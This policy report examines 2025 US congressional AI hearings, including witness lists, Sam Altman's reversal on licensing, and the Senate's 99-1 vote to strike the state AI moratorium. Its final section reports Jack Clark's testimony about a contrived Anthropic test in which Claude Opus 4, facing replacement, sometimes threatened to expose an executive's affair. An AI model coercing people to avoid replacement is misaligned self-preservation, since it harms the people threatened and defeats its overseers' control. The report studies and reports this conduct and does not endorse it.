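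If those inferences are right, seven of the eight House hearings had one minority witness and two to four majority witnesses. Republicans kept to the customary ratio, which gave Democrats seven places to fill and Republicans 21.

### Counting the appearances

The ten hearings had 40 witness appearances by 38 people, because Thierer testified at three of them. He had also testified on April 8 at a House Science subcommittee hearing on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the R Street Institute, where he works. His first three hearings covered China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI. At the first two, he called for a pause on state AI rules or federal preemption of them. At the third, he argued that broader AI regulation affects what the government itself can gain from the technology.

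An appearance counts here as safety testimony if safety is the main subject of the witness's prepared statement, regardless of the witness's employer or answers to questions. The count was made for this report, covers only the hearings in the table, and involves some judgment in borderline cases.

| Kind of witness | Appearances | Safety testimony, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 12 | 1 |
| Think tank | 12 | 1 |
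| University | 4 | 0 |
| Civil society | 4 | 1 |
| Trade body | 3 | 0 |
| Family | 3 | 0 |
| Government, current or former | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **3** |

The three witnesses are Clark and Beall, who appeared before the China committee, and Hammond, an economist who testified in September about AI systems that build their own successors. All three also discussed how the United States could stay ahead of China, so a stricter reader might count fewer of them.

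Several critics of the industry don't meet the rule. Schneier, a well-known security expert, testified about the danger of government data leaking through DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Richards is a scholar of privacy law. The parents at the chatbot hearing described terrible harm to their children from companion-style conversations with existing products, not from weapons or loss of control.

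Companies and trade bodies made 15 of the 40 appearances, or 38 percent. Witnesses with only a tech-industry label made up the same share in Leach's study of the 2023–2024 "Oversight of AI" series. The categories differ somewhat, but there is little sign that industry took a larger share of the seats in 2025. There was a bigger change in what industry witnesses asked for and who testified alongside them. Seven of the twelve think-tank appearances were by people from groups that generally favor free markets or light regulation of technology.

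None of the seven minority witnesses gave safety testimony. Democrats called witnesses on competition law, energy, consumer protection, privacy and data security. Republicans invited Hammond, the only House witness outside the China committee who came close to giving any. So the shortage of safety testimony can't be explained simply by one party keeping it out.

### "Winning the AI Race," May 8, 2025

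The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on May 8 was the most prominent of the year, and it shows the change in industry's position most clearly. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," and promised to look for restraints to remove. He described the four witnesses as representing the AI supply chain of infrastructure, hardware and software. The witnesses, none of them an independent scientist, were the chief executives of OpenAI, AMD (a chipmaker) and CoreWeave (which rents out computing power), and the president of Microsoft.

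Cruz opened by comparing AI with the early internet, which he said had flourished because Congress regulated it lightly in the 1990s. He objected even to government guidance on best practices, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Two of the witnesses, Altman and Smith, had endorsed licensing in 2023, which goes much further than guidance.

In May 2023 Altman had been specific about the licenses and tests he wanted. When Senator John Kennedy asked him for rules in plain English, Altman said a new agency should be able to take licenses away, according to Hendrix's transcript. The tests would cover, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild," and independent experts would audit compliance. Altman told Jon Ossoff that a model's ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold for licensing, and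 that smaller companies and open-source developers should face lighter rules.

Two years later, Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the country to adopt a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He added that limits on data, chips or products could lead people to use something better made elsewhere, and that he was nervous about standards being set too early. Smith agreed that Congress should be very careful to avoid pre-approval requirements, including at the state level.

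Press accounts emphasized the contrast. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that Altman was speaking in the same building as before but "with another political party in power." Tech Policy Press, introducing its transcript, wrote that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. That slightly overstates his answer, because Cruz had asked about government approval and had used the loaded term "heavy-handed" in his question. Before asking it, Cruz had also cited California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated." In fact, the state legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it.

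Altman's other answers were milder. He told Brian Schatz, Democrat of Hawaii, that self-regulation was not enough and "some policy is good," but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works." John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, and Altman called external testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

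Altman still supported testing, including by outsiders, but he no longer asked the government to make a model's release depend on the results, as he had in the central part of his 2023 proposal.

Altman had an argument for the change. He told Eric Schmitt, Republican of Missouri, that OpenAI's new features often reached the European Union late because of the long process required before release, and that he expected some safe and useful products never to reach such places. Users do lose out this way, and Altman had two more years' experience of the problem than in 2023. But his argument doesn't address the reason he had given for licensing. In 2023 he told Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency, but that the country would need one as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with roughly human-level ability in many fields. In *Testimony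 of Sam Altman*, his written statement for the 2025 hearing, Altman (2025) was "now confident" that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, so by his own account the situation that called for licenses was less than four years away.

Altman's four-page written statement has three sentences on safety. In them, he acknowledges that AGI will create new risks and says that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly. Most of the rest is about the benefits of AI, its falling cost and the need for more data centers, so the statement does not count as safety testimony. In his opening remarks, Altman set his script aside to talk about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis.

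In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi accused Altman of opposing all meaningful regulation and behaving as if AI had no major downside. The first charge is mostly right if meaningful regulation means something a company can't decline, but the second is too strong. Near the end of the hearing, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked about the "singularity," which Altman took to mean AI tools helping to create their own successors. Altman called it tremendously exciting and said that people had to approach it with "humility and some caution," though nobody asked him what the caution should consist of.

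Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Tim Sheehy, Republican of Montana, joked that he slept better about the Terminator knowing that these executives were in charge. Some Democrats were less deferential, but they pressed on other issues. Ed Markey raised discrimination, Tammy Duckworth raised cuts to research, and Schatz raised payment for the writers and artists whose work trains the models. Schatz also told the panel that he didn't think anybody, even on his side, was proposing European-style pre-approval. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing for high-risk AI less than two years earlier.

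Smith's position was less clear than Altman's. In the last minutes of the hearing, Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation, an idea that soon led to a fight over federal law. Smith answered that the federal government should be able to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews and the like." It isn't obvious how that fits with his earlier warning about pre-approval. He may have meant reviews that could not block a release, but no senator asked him to clarify.

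### One chair, two hearings

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, which is an obvious explanation for the change there, but they had held the House since January 2023. Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired the same House Oversight subcommittee in both Congresses. Her general hearings on the state of AI in March 2023 and September 2025 make a fairly good comparison.

The first hearing took place on March 8, 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release. The witnesses at the House Oversight Committee's hearing, *Advances in AI* (2023), were Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning professor at MIT; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Scott Crowder of IBM; and, for the minority, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Mace read an opening statement written by ChatGPT, in which she called for guidelines for AI development and a clear legal framework to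 hold companies accountable, according to the committee's press release, *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023).

Mądry told the panel he would be "extremely worried" about the future of AI if the government did not start asking questions, MIT News reported. Hickok said the country lacked the guardrails and expertise it needed. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that all four witnesses wanted guardrails before AI came into wide use. The Republican majority titled its summary of the hearing *Artificial Intelligence Poses Great Risks but Safe Integration Will Yield Positive Results* (2023).

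Those at the hearing shared the assumption that the government needed to act and was late in doing so, though Mace was not asking for heavy regulation. When she announced the hearing in *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she wanted guardrails that would not stifle innovation through "government overreach and inaction." None of the four witnesses seems to have made severe harm from advanced AI the main subject.

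Mace's majority witnesses at the September 17, 2025 hearing were Fabrizio, who runs a trade association for the electronics industry, and Hammond. According to the official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Mace opened by describing a race for leadership, which she likened to past contests over space and nuclear technology. Fabrizio asked Congress for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws, an idea the Senate had voted down eleven weeks earlier. Mace was sympathetic, saying that China, Russia and Iran had no guardrails and that a patchwork of state rules made it very difficult for companies to operate.

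But Mace also spent much of her question time on the singularity, and Hammond took the subject seriously. In his opening statement he had said that AI agents could take on tasks lasting a full working day within eight to fourteen months, a forecast that has held up well. He told members that the leaders of the AI companies were "deadly serious" about building systems that outperform people at everything. He thought the government should monitor the most advanced models in real time as a matter of national security, and do much more research on how to control such systems and understand how they work. Mace asked what would worry him most once AI could build better AI. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either of the systems or of the spread of dangerous abilities to people institutions could not cope with.

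Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness, was the panel's skeptic about AGI. She described people like herself as "far more skeptical" of it and of existential threats for the foreseeable future, because too little is known. She still wanted independent audits, human oversight and protection from fraud and discrimination, and she defended state laws. Hammond shared the concern about loss of control and Turner Lee supported binding rules, but no witness combined the two into a single case, as Bengio and Russell had in 2023.

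The comparison suggests that House Republicans were still interested in severe risk but no longer enthusiastic about regulation. But it covers only two hearings, and Mace held others, including one in December 2023 on White House AI policy. The 2025 panel also had one fewer witness, so a single different invitation would have changed its character.

### Why the lists changed

Party control explains more of the lack of safety testimony in the Senate than in the House. The five clearest safety witnesses of 2023 and 2024 all appeared before the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee under a Democratic chair, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became its chair in 2025. None of the nine Senate appearances in the table was safety testimony, compared with up to three of the 31 on the House lists. There is no sign that the House had heard much more before 2025.

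Even in the Senate, a chair's own views seem to matter at least as much as party. Cruz and Hawley, both in the Republican majority, ran completely different hearings in the same year. Hawley chaired the chatbot hearing, attacked AI companies for putting profit ahead of safety and said that victims should be able to sue them. At the same hearing, Blumenthal called for pre-deployment testing, according to Akin.

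The new president probably mattered more than the new Senate majority. In March 2023, a House Republican who called for guardrails was criticizing a Democratic administration for inaction. By September 2025, the White House had told agencies to remove barriers to AI and had backed preemption. A Republican chair who wanted strict rules would have had to oppose her own party's president. This would explain why Mace changed her tone even though control of the House had not changed. But this is an inference from timing, and she could have changed her mind for other reasons.

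Competition with China was the theme the parties agreed on. Freshfields noted this agreement in April, and it was plain at the May 8 hearing, where Cantwell was almost as eager for speed as Cruz. She said Congress should "allow these people to do what they do best," and her staff put the remarks at the top of their release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model in January, and several policymakers compared the shock to Sputnik.

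Competition with China was already a theme before 2025. Schmidt had come to Mace's first hearing as chair of a group devoted to American competitiveness, and Lindsey Graham had raised China with Altman in May 2023. The theme doesn't rule out safety testimony, since the committee on China held the 2025 hearing with the most of it. Worry about a rival can lead a member to ask for faster building or to ask what happens if either country builds something it can't control, but in 2025 most chairs asked about building faster.

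The influence of lobbying is harder to weigh. In the week of Altman's 2023 testimony, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that licenses would raise costs for competitors, protect OpenAI behind a "regulatory moat" and help China catch up. In September 2025 Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary hearing on preemption, entered a letter from the same group into the record, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads*. The Consumer Technology Association had a letter entered into the record on April 2, and its president appeared on a panel in September.

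Critics of the industry also submitted documents. The record of the June 4 hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), includes statements against the moratorium on state AI laws from Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. Both sides could add documents to the record, but only industry had a good chance of being called to testify. This shows whom the chairs preferred to hear, but not whether lobbying created that preference or appealed to one they already had.

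Much of the change in witnesses came from the change in subject. Committees invite chipmakers to discuss the AI supply chain and lawyers to discuss whether federal law should override state law. Brett Guthrie, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, later described his committee's April 9 hearing as dealing with the "existential opportunities and risks of AI technology." But its title was about energy and competitiveness, and the witnesses came from a memory-chip maker, a data company, a competitiveness think tank and the energy department. Wang, of the data company Scale AI, proposed a national reserve of government data for AI programs, according to Akin's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* (2025). Members could ask this panel about existential risk, but they were unlikely to get a specialist's answer.

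A committee chair who chooses chips, permits and state laws as hearing subjects has already decided not to hear most safety researchers, without having to reject any of them by name. Most likely, the president's agenda and the race with China affected who testified by setting the subjects, which then determined most of the invitations.

The companies' change of position affected the mood more than the count. If Altman had repeated his 2023 testimony on May 8, the total would have risen from three to four at most. But senators asking for licenses in 2023 could cite Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, while in 2025 Cruz could cite him against licensing.

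### Were safety scientists always rare?

The lack of safety testimony from academic scientists in 2025 may not be much of a change. Bengio and Russell were the only two academic scientists who gave safety testimony in the whole "Oversight of AI" series, both on the same afternoon. Mądry was the only university scientist at Mace's first hearing, and he worried mainly about a passive government. If two appearances in two years is the normal rate, their absence from ten hearings in 2025 could easily be chance.

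The objection holds for scientists but less well for safety testimony in general, much of which came from company leaders and former employees. Five of the 21 witnesses in the earlier series gave such testimony. At that rate, the 40 appearances in 2025 would have included nine or ten safety witnesses, but there were only three on a generous count. Without the hearings on journalism and elections, the earlier share rises to five in 13.

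However, comparing 2025 with that series probably exaggerates the fall, because two senators who worried about severe risk designed the series, while many chairs with different interests organized the hearings in the 2025 table. A fair comparison would include every AI hearing in both Congresses and account for sessions that produce no formal witness list. For example, at a later roundtable of Mace's old committee, members questioned AI executives and academics together about subjects that included whether a military model might refuse to take lethal action, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office.

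## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

Less than a week after Ted Cruz raised a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation at his May 8 hearing, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, without any federal law to replace them. The House passed the bill by one vote. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium several times, but on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Most of the opposition came from people worried about children, musicians and the powers of the states rather than about AI safety.

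### What the House text would have blocked

Section 43201 of the House bill barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. According to the bill text in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), the last category covered any computational process, including one built on ordinary statistics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making." A bank's credit-scoring formula could have qualified.

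The coalition, which opposed the ban, thought the ban would stop states from enforcing rules on bias in hiring, deepfakes in political campaigns and automated decisions about insurance. It would also have covered state laws on severe risk. It ruled out special requirements for the design, performance or documentation of AI models, so a state could not have used civil fines to make developers test a frontier model or publish a safety plan. If California's governor had signed SB 1047, the state could not have enforced most of it.

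States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy and provisions that carried criminal penalties. Supporters said states could also enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, as long as the laws treated AI like any other technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, told doubters to "read the freaking bill." The text was less clear than he suggested. It joined its conditions with "and," so a literal reading protected a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to help people deploy AI. A court might still have sided with Obernolte, since a fraud law does not regulate AI models in the first place.

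The committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24 on May 14, along party lines, according to the National Law Review. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, had tried to strike the moratorium, which he called a "giveaway to big tech." Before the full House voted, Republicans added the words about interstate commerce and the exemption for criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

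### The hearing on May 21

A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its hearing on AI regulation a week after the full committee approved the moratorium and a day before the House vote. Yvette Clarke, Democrat of New York, complained that members should have had the discussion before voting. The official record, the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that the session was mostly about the moratorium. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute supported it. Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst wanted one national framework in place of state rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed the moratorium. She was evidently the one "witness for Democrats" mentioned in a preview on R Street's website, *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*.

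Supporters argued mainly that small companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Obernolte said large companies could deal with "a thousand different State laws" but "two innovators in a garage" could not. However, most bills never become law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force, and Kak said about half of the proposed bills concerned deepfakes, which most startups have nothing to do with.

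The supporters' best example was Colorado, where the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed the first broad state AI law in 2024. He then publicly worried about its complexity and endorsed a federal moratorium. Thierer said Colorado officials had struggled even to define terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision." Kak replied that the law required only basic disclosures and impact assessments in high-stakes settings, and that technology lobbyists had called even transparency too burdensome.

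Supporters also appealed to the Constitution and to competition with China. Obernolte had told the committee that Congress has power over interstate commerce, and at the hearing Thierer said that states were interfering with a national market. Bhargava estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones, so even a few months' delay would matter. Heather warned against copying Europe's AI Act but also pointed out that Europe would not let each member country regulate AI on its own. His comparison also helps the moratorium's opponents, because Congress, unlike Europe, had no shared law to replace the separate ones.

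Democrats made this their main objection. Kathy Castor of Florida said Republicans were putting "the cart before the horse." Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but thought the moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act. In his statement, Pallone cited the House task force's report, which had recommended studying preemption and advised that any federal override define precisely what it covered.

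Obernolte answered this objection by blaming the states for the failure of federal privacy legislation. He said that once states had their own privacy laws, they fought to keep them, and that a pause would prevent the same thing from happening with AI. He said he hoped for "months, not years," and that the ten-year term was meant to get everyone to negotiate.

It isn't clear why a long ban would have had that effect. For ten years, delay would not have hurt companies that preferred no rules, and people who wanted rules would have lost their strongest means of pressure. A shorter ban, or one that began only when a federal law took effect, would have matched Obernolte's stated aim better. Trahan and Pallone also disputed his account of the privacy bill, saying Republican leaders had killed the bill under pressure from technology companies.

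Kak described harms that had already happened. A 14-year-old in Florida had killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and software in Michigan had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Thierer and Heather said existing consumer and civil rights laws could deal with such cases. Kak objected that people would have to rely on slow, expensive lawsuits, and that some harms could not be undone.

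Bhargava was a less reliable supporter of the moratorium than the other two business-friendly witnesses. He said that having no guardrails at all could cause real harm, and told Laurel Lee, Republican of Florida, that the government should require developers to disclose how they train and test models, provided the rules were minimal.

Nobody at the hearing raised loss of control. Heather mentioned the misuse of powerful AI systems, but as an argument against European disclosure rules, which he thought might spread dangerous know-how. The committee chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, dismissed the idea of sending algorithms to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for approval while China was "just turning them out." No witness defended the idea, although Altman had proposed a licensing system to senators two years earlier.

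### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans had 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. They therefore used budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and lets the Senate pass a bill on spending, taxes or debt by a simple majority. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, keeps unrelated policy out of such bills. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) explains that any senator can object to a provision under this rule. The presiding officer then rules with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure, and overriding that ruling takes 60 votes.

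Supporters of the moratorium had to attach it to a spending measure because a ban on enforcing state laws is not one itself. The House bill paired it with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Obernolte called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. His argument was weak, since a state law on hiring software, for example, was unlikely to stop the department from modernizing its systems.

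Cruz's committee released a different version on June 5. It offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, an existing broadband program, if they paused their AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported. This linked the ban more directly to the budget. LawAI explained that a state's promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid grant condition, but that letting private companies sue to block those laws was harder to justify as one.

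If Congress had divided the new money equally, each state would have received $10 million, which would have given California little reason to give up its AI laws. But the June 5 text also let the Commerce Department take back money it had already committed to states from the $42.45 billion program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). A state that kept its AI laws could therefore have lost far more than its share of the new money.

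Cruz revised the text on June 25, calling the moratorium a "temporary pause." The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, described the $500 million program as optional and said the pause would not affect laws that treated all technologies alike. That Friday, the parliamentarian allowed a narrower version to stay in the bill, States Newsroom reported. According to Reason, she did so after the committee specified that the condition would not apply to the whole broadband program.

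Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Republicans were using new money equal to 1.2 percent of the program to bind every state that received any of it. Citing LawAI, the conservative outlet The Daily Signal also warned that the Commerce Department could take back older grants for reasons such as poor performance, and that any state receiving the money afterward would have to comply with the moratorium. This was a practical risk because the department was already asking states to amend their grant agreements.

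| Version | Length | How it would have bound states | Link to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | $500 million for Commerce Department computer systems |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Condition of broadband funding | $500 million in new grants; power to take back older ones |
| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | "Temporary pause" for states taking new money | $500 million in new grants; older money in dispute |
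| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Same condition, with more exemptions | $500 million in new grants |

On June 11, Democrats on the committee asked Cruz to hold a markup. He took the text to the floor without one, so the Senate voted on the moratorium only once.

### Companies and the White House against state officials

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, as did the Chamber of Commerce. The industry group TechNet said a pause would help Congress and technology companies build a national framework.

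State officials who would have lost the power to enforce their own laws opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The breadth of the opposition made it hard for Republicans to dismiss it as a Democratic campaign. The attorneys general were worried about AI-generated explicit images, election deepfakes and software that helps landlords set rents, according to Castor's account of their letter at the May 21 hearing.

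Unions, civil rights organizations, consumer groups and faith-based groups also opposed the federal ban on state AI rules. Cantwell's office noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the opposition ran from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. These groups opposed the ban even though they disagreed about how much regulation AI needed.

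Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the moratorium as federal overreach that would prevent states from experimenting, according to Reason. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect laws on child safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which guards musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On June 18 she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of their states for an online discussion of what the moratorium would do to consumers.

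### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. It cut the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing some laws, including those on child safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and a person's name, image or voice. Axios (2025) reported that she dropped her plan to strike the provision.

The listed laws were exempt only if they applied to AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI, argued that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the deal. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their outputs, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. They thought a comma in the text made it likely that courts would apply the condition to every law on the list. At the very least, companies could have litigated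 the question.

Supporters read the text differently. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought the longer list made Blackburn's favored laws more likely to survive. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treated the additions as examples of general laws that the moratorium already spared. That reading works well for a law against fraud but is harder to apply to a law that a state wrote because of AI.

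A coalition of more than 130 groups raised much the same objection as Arnold and Bullock, arguing that many recent child safety laws burden AI systems by design because legislators wrote them to address problems that algorithms had created. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, preferred the original ten-year text in one respect, because the compromise would subject even long-standing common law to the burden test. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids," comparing it to the legal immunity that protects social media companies.

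Blackburn abandoned the agreement late Monday, about a day after announcing it. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). On the Senate floor, she pointed to the online privacy and deepfake bills that Congress had failed to pass. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, adding that the states had done so.

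### The overnight vote

By then the Senate was in the middle of a "vote-a-rama." Once debate time on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators can keep offering amendments, and the chamber votes on them one after another with very little discussion. The voting began at about 9:30 on Monday morning and lasted 27 hours. Blackburn, Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts offered the amendment to strike the AI section, and the Senate voted on it at around 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

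Cruz urged senators to remove his own provision and voted to remove it. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz told them Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and that Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the provision. Hours later the Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Trump signed it on July 4.

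### What 99 to 1 shows

The margin greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium. The Democratic caucus had 47 senators, and Andrews counted four Republicans who had opposed the ban from the start, including Blackburn. Together they made 51, enough for the simple majority needed to strike a provision. Without Blackburn they would have had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Her deal with Cruz might have saved the moratorium, and as the amendment votes began, Communications Daily (2025) still described Republicans as close to keeping a modified version.

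After she withdrew, senators had little reason to defend the provision. A senator who voted to keep it would probably have lost anyway, and would then have had to explain a recorded vote against child safety laws and the senator's own state government. Cruz and many of the other Republicans who voted with him were going along with the expected result. Cruz clearly had not changed his mind about state regulation, and the others probably hadn't either.

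Republican leaders also had to protect the rest of the bill. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they were still looking for enough votes at six that morning. In the House, which had passed its version by a single vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was threatening to oppose the final bill if the AI language stayed in. Dropping the moratorium was an easy way to remove one problem, though no direct evidence shows that this was why Cruz gave up.

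Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, saw the vote as a sign of how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties (Gross 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). Her view seems right about the campaign against the moratorium, and the breadth of the opposition before the vote is better evidence for it than the 99 votes.

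But there is little sign that the Senate was voting to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. After the vote, Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn talked about children and artists, and Paul's objection concerned federal power. None of them made an argument about AI weapons or loss of control. The compromise is even better evidence, because the laws its negotiators named as the ones they most wanted to save did not include those requiring safety tests or safety plans from frontier developers. Blackburn would have accepted a five-year pause on such laws if she had trusted the exemptions for children and musicians.

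The Senate also did not reject preemption in principle. Blackburn objected to overriding state laws before there was a federal standard, and said that states had to stay free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the dispute as part of a long argument over technology policy, in which states act because Congress has not, and disagreements over preemption then help to defeat federal bills. Guthrie promised to keep trying, and within weeks the AI Action Plan proposed using other federal money to discourage state rules.

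Whatever the senators intended, the vote still mattered for AI safety because it left states free to regulate frontier models when there was no federal law regulating them and Trump had ended the federal reporting requirement. The amendment benefited both parents who wanted rules for chatbots and researchers worried about loss of control.

### What safety groups contributed

Safety groups joined the campaign mostly as members of a much larger coalition. Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI safety, wrote with others to the Speaker of the House on May 13, and the subcommittee included the letter in the record of its May 21 hearing. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the House and Senate texts in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The group also hosted a letter from 260 state lawmakers on its website, according to a citation in Law360. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had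 warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, also publicly opposed the moratorium.

Researchers were less visible, and no safety scientist testified on May 21. DLA Piper listed AI researchers among the critics, but the arguments it reported from them and from state lawmakers were about election deepfakes and automated decisions. These arguments were sensible because legislators already had laws on those subjects to defend, while few states had any on frontier models.

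LawAI has the best claim to have influenced the outcome. It published its criticism of the burden test within hours of the deal, and Axios (2025) reported that the same language drew much of the early pushback. Blackburn then rejected the language as unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. This timing is consistent with LawAI's influence, but child safety groups, unions and Cantwell's office were also attacking the language, and Blackburn had much closer ties to the child safety cause than to anyone working on frontier risk.

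## Where AI risk was still discussed in 2025 hearings

Severe AI risk barely came up in the fight over the moratorium, but members and witnesses discussed it elsewhere in Congress in 2025. On June 25, six days before the Senate struck the moratorium, members of a House committee on competition with China asked witnesses about AI systems that might escape human control. In September, three parents told a Senate subcommittee what had happened to their sons after months of conversation with chatbots. Democrats' witnesses raised other dangers at House hearings. In spring 2026, some House members described their own fears at an informal meeting.

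### Loss of control and the race with China

Three witnesses testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). They were Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. The chair, John Moolenaar, Republican of Michigan, opened by comparing AI to the space race. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe."

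Clark told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He thought companies could build "powerful AI," which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. People might misuse such systems, and the systems might also do things their creators did not intend.

Clark illustrated the second danger with a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The company had the model act as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it access to the firm's emails. These implied that the firm would soon replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude tried to preserve itself by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, though nobody had yet seen this in ordinary use.

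This was more concrete evidence than the King Midas comparison Stuart Russell had offered senators in 2023. Clark described something a model had actually done, although the situation was contrived and he didn't say how often it happened. He then used the example to make an argument about China, saying of such risks that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China." The test doesn't show that, because the model was American and finding a fault doesn't mean knowing how to fix it.

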